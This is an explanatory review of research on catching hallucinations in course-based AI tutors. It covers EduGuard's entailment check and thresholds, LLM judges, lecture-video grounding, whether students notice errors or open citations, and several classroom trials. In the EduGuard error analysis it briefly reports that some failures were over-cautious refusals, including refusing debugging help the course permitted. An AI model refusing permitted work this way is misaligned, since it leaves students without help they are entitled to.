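*EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into a tutor for introductory programming. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, writes the answers, and a separate entailment model checks them. An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and estimates how likely the passage is to entail the claim, contradict it or do neither.

For each claim, EduGuard retrieves the three closest passages from the course material and scores the claim against each one. If the highest entailment probability is at least 0.65, the claim counts as supported. The software then calculates:

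unsupported share = claims with a highest score below 0.65 / all claims

If the share is above 20%, Llama rewrites the answer once, using feedback from the check. If the second draft also fails, the tutor offers guidance instead of an answer. The tutor also rewrites answers that give away too much of an assignment.

Three of the four claims in the invented answer are unsupported. That is 75%, above EduGuard's 20% limit, so EduGuard would rewrite the answer. If an answer has five claims and the only unsupported one is that the course starts at 0.1, the unsupported share is exactly 20% and the answer passes. With three supported claims instead of four, the same error would raise the share to 25% and the answer would fail. A ten-claim answer can pass with two errors. Adding supported claims therefore helps an answer pass, even though the student still gets the wrong number.

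One reason to allow some failures is that the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, at random. A fully supported answer with ten claims then has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Under the 20% rule, a rewrite would require at least three false alarms, which has about a 1% chance of happening.

EduGuard uses only the entailment probability, so it counts a wrong starting value the same as a harmless addition. A better rule could reject any answer with a clearly contradicted claim and keep the 20% allowance for claims that the course doesn't mention. Yu and colleagues are stricter and flag the whole answer if even one claim is contradicted or not mentioned.

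### Benchmark results

Hossain and colleagues ran two tests and a pilot with ten students. For the first test, instructors and teaching assistants wrote 600 questions on concepts, debugging, misconceptions and assignments, including 60 attempts to extract a direct answer and 60 questions that mixed Bangla and English. The second test used 150 questions from public forum posts about CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course.

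| Method | Correct, 600 questions | Grounding | Hallucination | Hallucination, 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a tutoring prompt | 84.2% | 58.7% | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama with a tutoring prompt | 82.5% | 55.5% | 16.8% | Not reported |
| Basic RAG | 84.8% | 76.4% | 10.8% | Not reported |
| RAG modelled on another tutor, LPITutor | 86.6% | 80.9% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| RAG with the course's assignment rules | 87.4% | 82.0% | 7.9% | Not reported |
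| RAG in which Llama checks its own answer | 88.1% | 83.5% | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| EduGuard | 90.1% | 89.4% | 4.9% | 6.8% |

EduGuard did best on every measure. But on the smaller test of 150 forum questions, its hallucination rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 10.8%, and the self-checking version's from 5.4% to 13.8%. These ranges overlap so much that the test can't confirm that EduGuard hallucinates less.

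The reported grounding and hallucination rates don't match their formulas. Hossain and colleagues define grounding as the share of all claims that are supported, and hallucination as the share that are unsupported. The two rates should therefore add up to 100%, but EduGuard's add up to 94.3% and GPT-4o-mini's to 73.6%. The written definition of hallucination covers only unsupported claims "presented as factual feedback", so the count may leave out suggestions and hedged statements. If the grounding rates are right, 10.6% of EduGuard's claims lack support, more than twice its reported hallucination rate of 4.9%. For GPT-4o-mini the figure is 41.3%, so the ranking stays the same.

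It is also unclear who or what counted the supported claims. Three teaching assistants rated the answers, and the paper gives their level of agreement on correctness and teaching quality but not on grounding or hallucination. If EduGuard's own entailment model did the counting, the tutor would score well partly because it had already rewritten the answers that failed that model's check.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the entailment check, the hallucination rate rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. When Llama checked its own answers instead, the rate was 7.7%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the model that checks answers should be separate from the one that writes them. But using Llama as the checker also replaced a model made for comparing texts with a small general one, which may be worse at that task.

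Changing the 20% limit shows what the check costs:

| Highest unsupported share allowed | Hallucination | Safe answers needlessly refused or rewritten | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Lowering the limit from 20% to 10% reduces hallucination by 1.1 percentage points but nearly doubles the needless interventions. The 20% row matches the main results, so the team apparently compared the limits on the test questions. The best limit might be different for a new course.

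### Why a poor detector can still improve a tutor

EduGuard's gains seem to conflict with Sinha's tests. In those tests, an entailment score set to catch about 94% of HaluEval's hallucinations also flagged every faithful answer. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of the faithful answers.

Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the answers. Many of HaluEval's faithful answers are only a word or two long, and a passage can't entail a bare "0.01" because it isn't a statement. EduGuard first splits its answers into claims, so its entailment model receives full sentences.

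The two studies also measured different things. Sinha tested how well the scores separate good answers from bad ones, whereas Hossain and colleagues evaluated the answers after rewriting. An inaccurate check can still improve those answers. A false alarm usually leads only to a second draft, which Llama writes with a reminder of what lacked support, and a refusal contains few claims that could be wrong. Hossain and colleagues don't report how often their entailment model was right about individual claims. Their results are therefore good evidence for checking and rewriting, but not for showing students a "supported" badge beside each sentence.

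### Ragas faithfulness

The Ragas faithfulness score uses a language model, instead of an entailment model, to split the answer into claims and judge them. The invented answer would score 1/4, since the passages support one of its four claims. In Rumble and colleagues' test at Abertay University, answers averaged 0.69 in machine learning and 0.50 in psychology. The difference between machine learning and the other computing course could be due to chance, but psychology scored significantly lower than both.

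Rumble and colleagues suggest that the tutor's instructions caused some of the drop, because they wrote and tuned those instructions for the machine learning course alone. Gaps in the course material may also lower the scores, and they point out that staff could therefore use low scores to find where the materials fail to cover the syllabus.

On average, 31–50% of the claims in an answer lacked support, well above EduGuard's limit of 20%. Rewriting an answer wouldn't help where the material is missing, so a tutor that followed EduGuard's rule would have to decline many of those questions or leave out most of the answer.

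Ragas scores agree fairly well with human ones. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of Ragas for the programming language R, reports 90.1–93.1% agreement with human annotators on faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people and GPT-5.1 scored the same 50 answers. The two people's scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with GPT-5.1's.

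### How accurate are language-model judges?

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested more recent models on an error much like giving 0.1 instead of 0.01. They had a language model change one fact throughout a set of passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance to a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered questions from the altered passages, and the same three models judged every answer against the original passages.

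The judges caught the altered fact 84.6% of the time when an answer repeated it, and 66.7% of the time when an answer gave both the old and the new value. They raised few false alarms. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found none that was clearly false, usually because the judge had flagged some other real error. The test covers only contradictions, so it doesn't show how often the judges would catch an invented claim like the Adam recommendation.

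Each model caught errors in its own answers about as well as the other two models did. The difference was 0.5 percentage points, well within chance. This makes it more likely that Llama did badly as EduGuard's checker because it is a small model than because it was checking its own answers.

Results on mixed collections are lower. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a checker that matches the best published ones on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets, with an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%. It scored 87.8% on RAGTruth but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. Flawed examples in the benchmark account for some of the shortfall. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an audit that found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled across LLM-AggreFact and a second dataset.

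People find the task hard too. Chen and colleagues estimate that their trained annotators were right about 77% of the time working alone, so the team collected several votes for each sentence. On the same data, a 2024 Claude model caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Its F1 score fell from about 0.72 on sources of 1,000–5,000 characters to 0.62 on longer ones. A transcript reaches 5,000 characters after roughly six minutes of lecture, so a judge should get short segments where possible.

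Using a different model as the judge can change the results considerably. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, the detection rate rose from 72% to 98% on one dataset and from 92% to 99% on another. But on the second dataset, the share of flagged answers that were unfaithful fell from 78% to 66%. A tutor's staff would notice the extra false alarms, although Yu and colleagues call the performance "broadly stable".

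Average scores can hide this kind of disagreement. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave the assistant's answers an average of 1.67 for groundedness, and people gave them 1.63. But agreement on individual answers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For correctness, the kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers higher than people did. Scores like these could be used to track a tutor's average over a term, but they would be a poor basis for blocking a particular answer.

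Mistakes in the checking software can also affect a study's conclusions. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) withdrew one of its earlier arguments because the scorer had worked from truncated text. It recommends first comparing automated scores with human labels on a sample, and not treating agreement between two models as agreement with people.

### Judging recorded lectures

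Judges do worse when they have to search long recordings. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) uses about 100 hours of video in each of seven subjects, including education. For each question, a model wrote a correct answer and four worse ones with visual errors that the transcript wouldn't reveal. Judges had to pick the better of two answers using still images selected by a search, along with the transcript or sound.

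The best judge overall, Gemini 3.7 Flash, chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a sample. On the 90 education pairs, Gemini scored 68% and Qwen-3.8-Max did best with 76%. More video made the task harder. Qwen-3.7-Flash's accuracy fell from 73.6% with about an hour of relevant material to 67.5% with the full 100 hours.

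Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong and found that most of the errors came from missing evidence. In about 61% of the pairs, the search missed the deciding passage. In another 15%, it found the passage, but the selected images didn't show the relevant moment. The judge misread a clear image in only about 6%. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports 95.8% agreement between people and a judge that was given the correct answer, which a tutor doesn't have when a student asks something new.

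*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checked 11,943 claims from a search system that cites videos, and found that 3.7–18.7% had no support in the cited video. Most of these were overstatements or unverifiable details rather than contradictions. Some claims that seemed unsupported by the transcript were supported by what was on screen. A check that uses only a lecture's transcript will therefore wrongly flag claims based on what the lecturer wrote on the board but didn't say.

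### What a text check can't settle

Hossain and colleagues sorted 110 of EduGuard's errors by cause. Incomplete retrieval was the most common, at 31%. If the search misses the 12:40 passage, the correct claim that the course starts at 0.01 will look unsupported. Claims that something is absent are even harder to check. To confirm that "the course doesn't cover Adam", a checker would need to go through all the material, because an empty search result may only mean that the search failed.

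Another 24% involved code that someone would have to run or trace. For example, a tutor may tell a student that a loop prints the numbers from 0 to 9. The lecture can support the general rule about loops, but someone has to run the student's code or work through it line by line to see what this loop prints. Software can run the code in isolation, but a successful run covers only the inputs tested.

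Derivations have a similar problem. Suppose the lecturer gives the rule "new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient", and the tutor applies it to a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01. The correct result is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. If the tutor writes 0.3, every symbol still matches the lecture, so the checker has to do the arithmetic to find the mistake. A calculator or algebra program is more reliable for this than an entailment score.

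Some claims depend on more than one lecture. EduGuard scores a claim against one passage at a time, so "the course later divides its starting rate by ten" would fail if the two rates appear in different lectures. Yu and colleagues deal with this by checking each claim against short overlapping stretches of the source, then against the whole source. The second pass raised the detection rate from 66% to 72% on one dataset but made no overall difference on another. A whole course may be too long for a judge to read reliably.

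A passage can also support a claim that another passage overturns. If the lecturer says in a later lecture, "from now on we'll start at 0.001", the 12:40 passage still supports the claim that the course starts at 0.01, and the student gets an outdated value. *The Warrant Gap* labels such cases separately, but its method doesn't solve them. Builders can reduce the risk by searching for later passages on the same subject before accepting a claim about course rules.

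Finally, the lecturer may make a mistake, such as a slip of the tongue. The check then accepts claims that repeat the mistake and rejects claims that correct it. Comparing important claims with the textbook as well would expose some of these mistakes, but someone who teaches the course has to decide which source to follow when the two disagree.

### When a claim fails

The right response depends on why the claim failed, so a tutor shouldn't treat all failures alike.

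**Deleting the claim** suits the invented Adam recommendation, because the answer loses nothing without it. CourseBlueprint, Islam and colleagues' system for generating teaching videos, includes an optional check in which a model removes contradicted and unsupported claims from the narration while keeping its structure and length. Keeping the length is risky, because the model has to fill the gap with new, unchecked text. The team switched the check off in its experiments to save money, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

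The claim about small learning rates is worth keeping if another source confirms it and the tutor labels it as coming from outside the lecture. A label wouldn't justify keeping the value 0.1, because it contradicts the course.

The tutor should **rewrite** the 0.1 claim, because deleting it would leave the student's question unanswered. It should replace the number with 0.01 and check the result again. After all three repairs, the answer reads, "The course starts at 0.01. Too large a rate can make the loss go up. The lecture doesn't cover this, but too small a rate makes training slow." EduGuard's limit of one rewrite is sensible, because repeated rewriting takes time and gives a flawed checker more chances to pass a bad draft.

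If the course has no answer to a question, the tutor should decline to answer, say why, and offer something related. When a student asked which question would be on the quiz, EduGuard marked the predictions as unsupported and offered practice objectives instead. But 15% of the errors that Hossain and colleagues examined were over-cautious refusals, including refusals to give debugging help that the course allowed. A tutor can often answer the supported part of a question and decline only the rest.

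*TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a generator of science assessments that leaves failed items unchanged and shows them to the teacher, worst-supported first, with a report on the evidence. The teacher then accepts, edits or discards them. This avoids automatic repairs that make items worse, and lets the teacher settle cases that a text check can't, such as when the lecturer made a mistake.

Staff have to be paid for the time they spend reviewing answers. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, recommends that a named tutor with subject expertise check them before release, and that universities count this work in the tutor's workload. It also suggests logging the time spent and the changes made, so that a decline in checking becomes visible before it affects students. Checking before release works for study notes, but a student with a question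 at midnight can't wait for staff. The AI tutor could instead give the supported part of its answer at once and send the rest to staff, who could approve a reply for the next student who asks.

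## What students do with linked answers, and what is known about learning

A student with a question at midnight can also check the answer alone, by opening its link and listening to the lecturer. This works well for some errors. If the tutor says that the invented course starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and links to 12:40, anyone who opens the link will hear "0.01". But if the tutor says that too large a learning rate always raises the loss, the student has to notice that the lecturer said "can" and know why the difference matters, so someone who missed the lecture may hear nothing wrong.

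SAM's users had few errors to notice, so researchers who want to know whether learners catch mistakes have to show them some.

### Whether learners notice errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot for introductory statistics. Their 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or use search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the lead researcher's university.

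The errors also lowered scores. Learners who encountered them got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that participants weren't assigned to groups purely at random, but a gap this large is hard to explain by differences between the participants. The scores come from practice during the session, so they don't show how long the effect lasted.

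Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help beginners much. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Scores fell most among women and people who knew less about the subject. Tiffany Li, the lead researcher, suggests that instructors could withhold such a chatbot until students have learned the basics.

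Students who know the subject can do much better. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1 to physics questions, two of them wrong. All had taken or were taking a relevant course. They accepted a wrong solution in only 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%), but rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinations, which is a harsh reading of a 92% detection rate. The rejected correct answers seem at least as concerning, because a student who distrusts a sound explanation doesn't benefit from it.

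Students in the survey had to give a verdict on every solution, whereas Li's participants could ignore the report button. That may explain as much of the difference as prior knowledge does. Medical trainees have done worse than the engineers on similar tasks. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) cites two studies. In one, final-year medical students correctly evaluated a median of 56% of AI answers when they had to justify their verdicts. In the other, trainee family doctors identified planted hallucinations with 55% accuracy.

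In one experiment, errors in feedback seemed to do no harm. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. One group got accurate feedback, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got none. The learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who got none, but they were also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners worked harder because they noticed the errors.

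That finding probably doesn't carry over to a course tutor. People soon learn to distrust feedback that is always wrong, but a tutor that is right nine times out of ten gives them little reason to check each answer closely. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is closer to that situation, and the published summary reports no significant gain for it. The summary also contradicts itself about whether learners found wrong feedback more useful or less, so that result is best ignored.

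Changing how the chatbot writes helps a little. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter answers made logical errors easier to spot but didn't lead learners to consult other resources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, people adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't show students which answers to check, whereas the claim-by-claim checks described earlier could put a warning only where the evidence is missing.

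### Whether people open citations

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often people hovered over or clicked on the references in chatbot answers. Both rates were below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT's users checked references most, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

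People may take a citation as a sign of quality without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust further. One good link in a tutor's answer could therefore lead students to trust a whole paragraph. Colson and Ballard warn of a similar halo effect, in which a reader who has confirmed one statement becomes more confident in the statements around it. In the invented answer, a student who opens the link for the claim about large learning rates will find that claim fully supported, and may then also believe the recommendation of Adam.

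The evidence on whether people notice wrong citations is mixed. The same study found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. But *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found no sign that participants noticed invalid references. Those who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more, but the validity of that answer's references didn't significantly affect their trust. The results may differ because a random source looks out of place at a glance. A tutor's wrong link usually opens the right course and often the right topic, so students are probably more likely to miss it.

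Effort also affects whether people check sources. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 14 of 21 users of AI search tools found that verifying sources made extra work, and 12 had trouble with the citation formats. One said numbered references meant nothing to them because they never used them at work. A label like "Lecture 3, 12:40" is easier to understand, and playing ten seconds of video takes less effort than reading a web page. Students may therefore open lecture links more often than these figures suggest, but none of the four studies tested this, since they all looked at general chatbots and search tools.

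### Askademia at Berkeley

Askademia answers students' questions while they watch recorded lectures at the University of California, Berkeley. It searches the speech, the on-screen text and the course notes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Mittal, Tang and colleagues compared 4,511 questions that students asked Askademia with 992 that students typed to teaching assistants during live lectures. The questions came from two large courses, one in computer science and one in data science, with about 1,500 students in total.

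The computer science students asked Askademia an average of 93 questions per lecture, compared with 24 in the live channel. The data science students asked 72 and 17. Use of Askademia surged around the midterm exams, which suggests that many students were revising. Across the term, 121 people asked it at least five questions, while 31 asked that many in the live channel.

In Askademia, 51% of questions belonged to a cluster of two or more that one student asked at the same point in a recording. This supports the approach of systems such as ALIVE, which use the pause position to rank passages, because it shows that students stop the video and ask several things about one moment. In another 230 cases, which Mittal and colleagues call "rewind" questions, a student asked about an earlier point in a lecture after asking about a later one. These students may not have followed a link, since people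 also go back through a lecture on their own.

Definitions made up 40% of computer science questions on Askademia, compared with 25% of live questions. Students on Askademia were also more likely to state something confidently and ask for confirmation (9% compared with 4%), as in "Bias is the expected difference between predicted and actual though right". A wrong reply to such a question can turn a small misunderstanding into a firm belief. GPT-4o sorted all the questions by type, and its labels matched a human's for 81% of a test sample, so the percentages are approximate.

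The higher question counts don't prove that an AI tutor makes students more curious, because students chose which channel to use, and a recording is available for weeks while a live lecture lasts 80 minutes. Mittal and colleagues studied only the questions, so their results can't show whether the answers were right or whether anyone learned more.

### BLADE: evidence in place of a direct answer

BLADE, an assistant for a language processing course at the University of Florida, declines to solve assignments and points students to the course material. Its answers explain a concept and cite textbook passages, slides and lecture transcripts with timestamps (Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr, *BLADE*, 2026).

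Of about 200 students on the course, 85 volunteered for three short multiple-choice quizzes. Each student took one quiz with BLADE alone, one with the course materials alone and one with both, in an order that depended on their group. Proctoring software blocked everything else, including ChatGPT. Students then reported which resources they had used:

| Available | BLADE only | Both | Materials only | Nothing |
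|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 48 | – | – | 37 |
| BLADE and course materials | 24 | 18 | 11 | 32 |
| Course materials | – | – | 37 | 48 |

(The paper prints 48 instead of 32 in the second row, but that would make 101 students.)

When students had both BLADE and the course materials, 42 used BLADE, and 24 of those never consulted the materials directly. This is disappointing because BLADE is meant to send students to the sources, although some may have found the cited excerpts sufficient. Many students used no resources, even in a quiz that allowed them.

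Quiz scores didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Students with access to both resources scored 6.8 points higher than those with BLADE alone, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). But students who actually used both scored significantly lower, by 15 points, than those who used only BLADE.

The two results are compatible because access to both was assigned at random, but students chose whether to use them. A student who is stuck will try everything available, so the low scores may reflect difficulty with the quiz rather than harm from switching between sources, as Jayaweera and colleagues note. They didn't assess whether BLADE's answers were accurate or compare it with a tutor that answers directly, so their study doesn't show whether presenting evidence is the better approach.

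### Asking for help in private

Gray and Hobbs built Beacon, the programming tutor that rewrites follow-up questions, for students who hesitate to ask a lecturer because they are anxious or afraid of being judged. They evaluated it through questionnaires and interviews with students and staff. Students said its answers fitted the module and they trusted it more than general chatbots. They saw it as something to try before going to a lecturer, but were still cautious about accepting its answers without checking.

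This is useful evidence about how a course tutor feels to use, but it doesn't show that anxious students asked for more help than before or that their work improved. The success Gray and Hobbs describe also carries a risk, because the students who gain most from a private tutor are the least likely to ask a lecturer whether the tutor was right.

Visible sources can have a similar effect on confidence. Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman (2026), in *Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, encouraged 284 medical students at Bristol to use NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Only nine took part in the evaluation, and three of those had hardly used it. One participant said that NotebookLM "in a sense" solved the problem of hallucinations, but also described checking AI answers against textbooks and lecture slides.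 The group was too small to show how common either attitude is.

### Teaching students to check a claim

Colson and Ballard argue that "double-check the answer" is poor advice because it doesn't tell students what to check or how. They propose teaching a procedure with five steps, meant for medical students but easy to apply to the invented answer about learning rates:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** The student does by hand what an automatic checker does first.
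2. **Decide what kind of evidence each claim needs.** The claims about 0.1 and Adam are about what the lecturer said, so a textbook can't settle them. The claim that a small rate makes training slow is about the subject, and a textbook can.
3. **Decide how much checking each claim deserves.** A value that the student will use in graded work deserves more than a passing remark.
4. **Look at the evidence itself.** The student plays the recording at 12:40 and doesn't rely on the tutor's summary of it.
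5. **Decide what to do and write down why.** The student corrects the number, sets the claim about Adam aside, and asks the lecturer if it matters.

A class can practise this in an hour, first with sources the teacher supplies and later with ones the students find. Colson and Ballard haven't tested whether it improves anyone's judgement. They acknowledge that it takes time and subject knowledge, and that splitting answers into claims may overload beginners.

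The evidence for more general guidance is better. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials of a course-specific assistant for econometrics students in Chile. Before the midterm exam, a third of the students received messages encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results didn't improve.

In a trial with 289 students, about half were sent three emails before the final exam on how to use the assistant well. The emails suggested working step by step, gave prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and encouraged students to verify answers. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam than the rest and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

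Students improved on open questions that required reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice ones. Gallegos sent all the advice together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from verifying answers. The practice questions may have produced most of it.

### EduGuard's pilot

Hossain and colleagues tested their claim-checking tutor, EduGuard, with ten undergraduates. Each student solved one programming task with EduGuard and a matched one with GPT-4o-mini, and took a short test before and after each. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 68.4% to 81.2%, which is the change in scores from before to after using EduGuard, not a comparison with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, scores rose from 67.9% to 74.2%, so final scores were seven percentage points higher with EduGuard.

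With ten students, the plausible ranges for the two final scores overlap (74–88% for EduGuard and 67–81% for GPT-4o-mini). The rate of overreliance, which includes copying an answer unchanged, was 17% with EduGuard and 38% with GPT-4o-mini, but the plausible ranges for these rates also overlap slightly. EduGuard also gives hints and refuses to write full solutions, so any real benefit might come from those features instead of from checking claims. Hossain and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the tests came immediately after the sessions, so they did not measure what students remembered a month later.

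### The Maryland trial

The largest trial of a course-based tutor so far took place at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which ones would add the tutor to their course pages. Fifteen instructors added it, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

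The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval to answer from materials that each instructor selected. These included lecture recordings, according to UMD's own page, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a critical newsletter article by L O L G O P (2026), reports that the answers came with citations and links to lecture timestamps. As described, the tutor was much like those in the earlier sections.

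When Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. First-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, had an estimated loss in grades more than twice that of other students.

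The estimate for grades across all the courses is weaker, at 0.29 standard deviations, and is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, omits this figure, but a later version includes it. Participation fell by a similar amount in both comparisons.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access to the tutor ever tried it, and about 40% of these had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science courses. Of the requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The tutor also had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end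 of term.

Bartanen argues that the findings lack face validity because a tool so few people used should have had almost no effect on average grades. If the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations came from the 15% who used the tutor, their grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37/0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A few questions before an exam are very unlikely to have had so large an effect.

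Something else must therefore explain the drop. The university says that the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor but never used it. The tutor's presence may have changed the course for everyone, for example by making AI use seem normal, so that students turned to ChatGPT more often and did less of the work themselves. The drop could also be due to chance. The researchers randomised instructors, not students, and with only 30 instructors, one group could happen to include stricter graders or people who put less on their course pages. The same-course comparison used only some of the 30. Bartanen's objection is a strong reason to doubt that using the tutor harmed students, but it doesn't rule out an effect of offering it.

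Use can be much higher when teachers assign the work. Barshay describes another study by Liu, in which half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week in a maths practice program with an AI tutor. Those pupils scored higher on a year-end test, but the study had no randomised comparison, so they may simply have been more motivated.

The Maryland trial compared classes that had the whole tutor with classes that had no tutor, and did not test hallucination or evidence links. About 85% of the students with access never saw an answer. The trial's relevance to linked answers is that tying a tutor to course material does not by itself ensure learning. The university has drawn a similar conclusion and now tells instructors that access to a tutor is not in itself a form of teaching, and that students should use it to supplement course materials, problem-solving and office hours.
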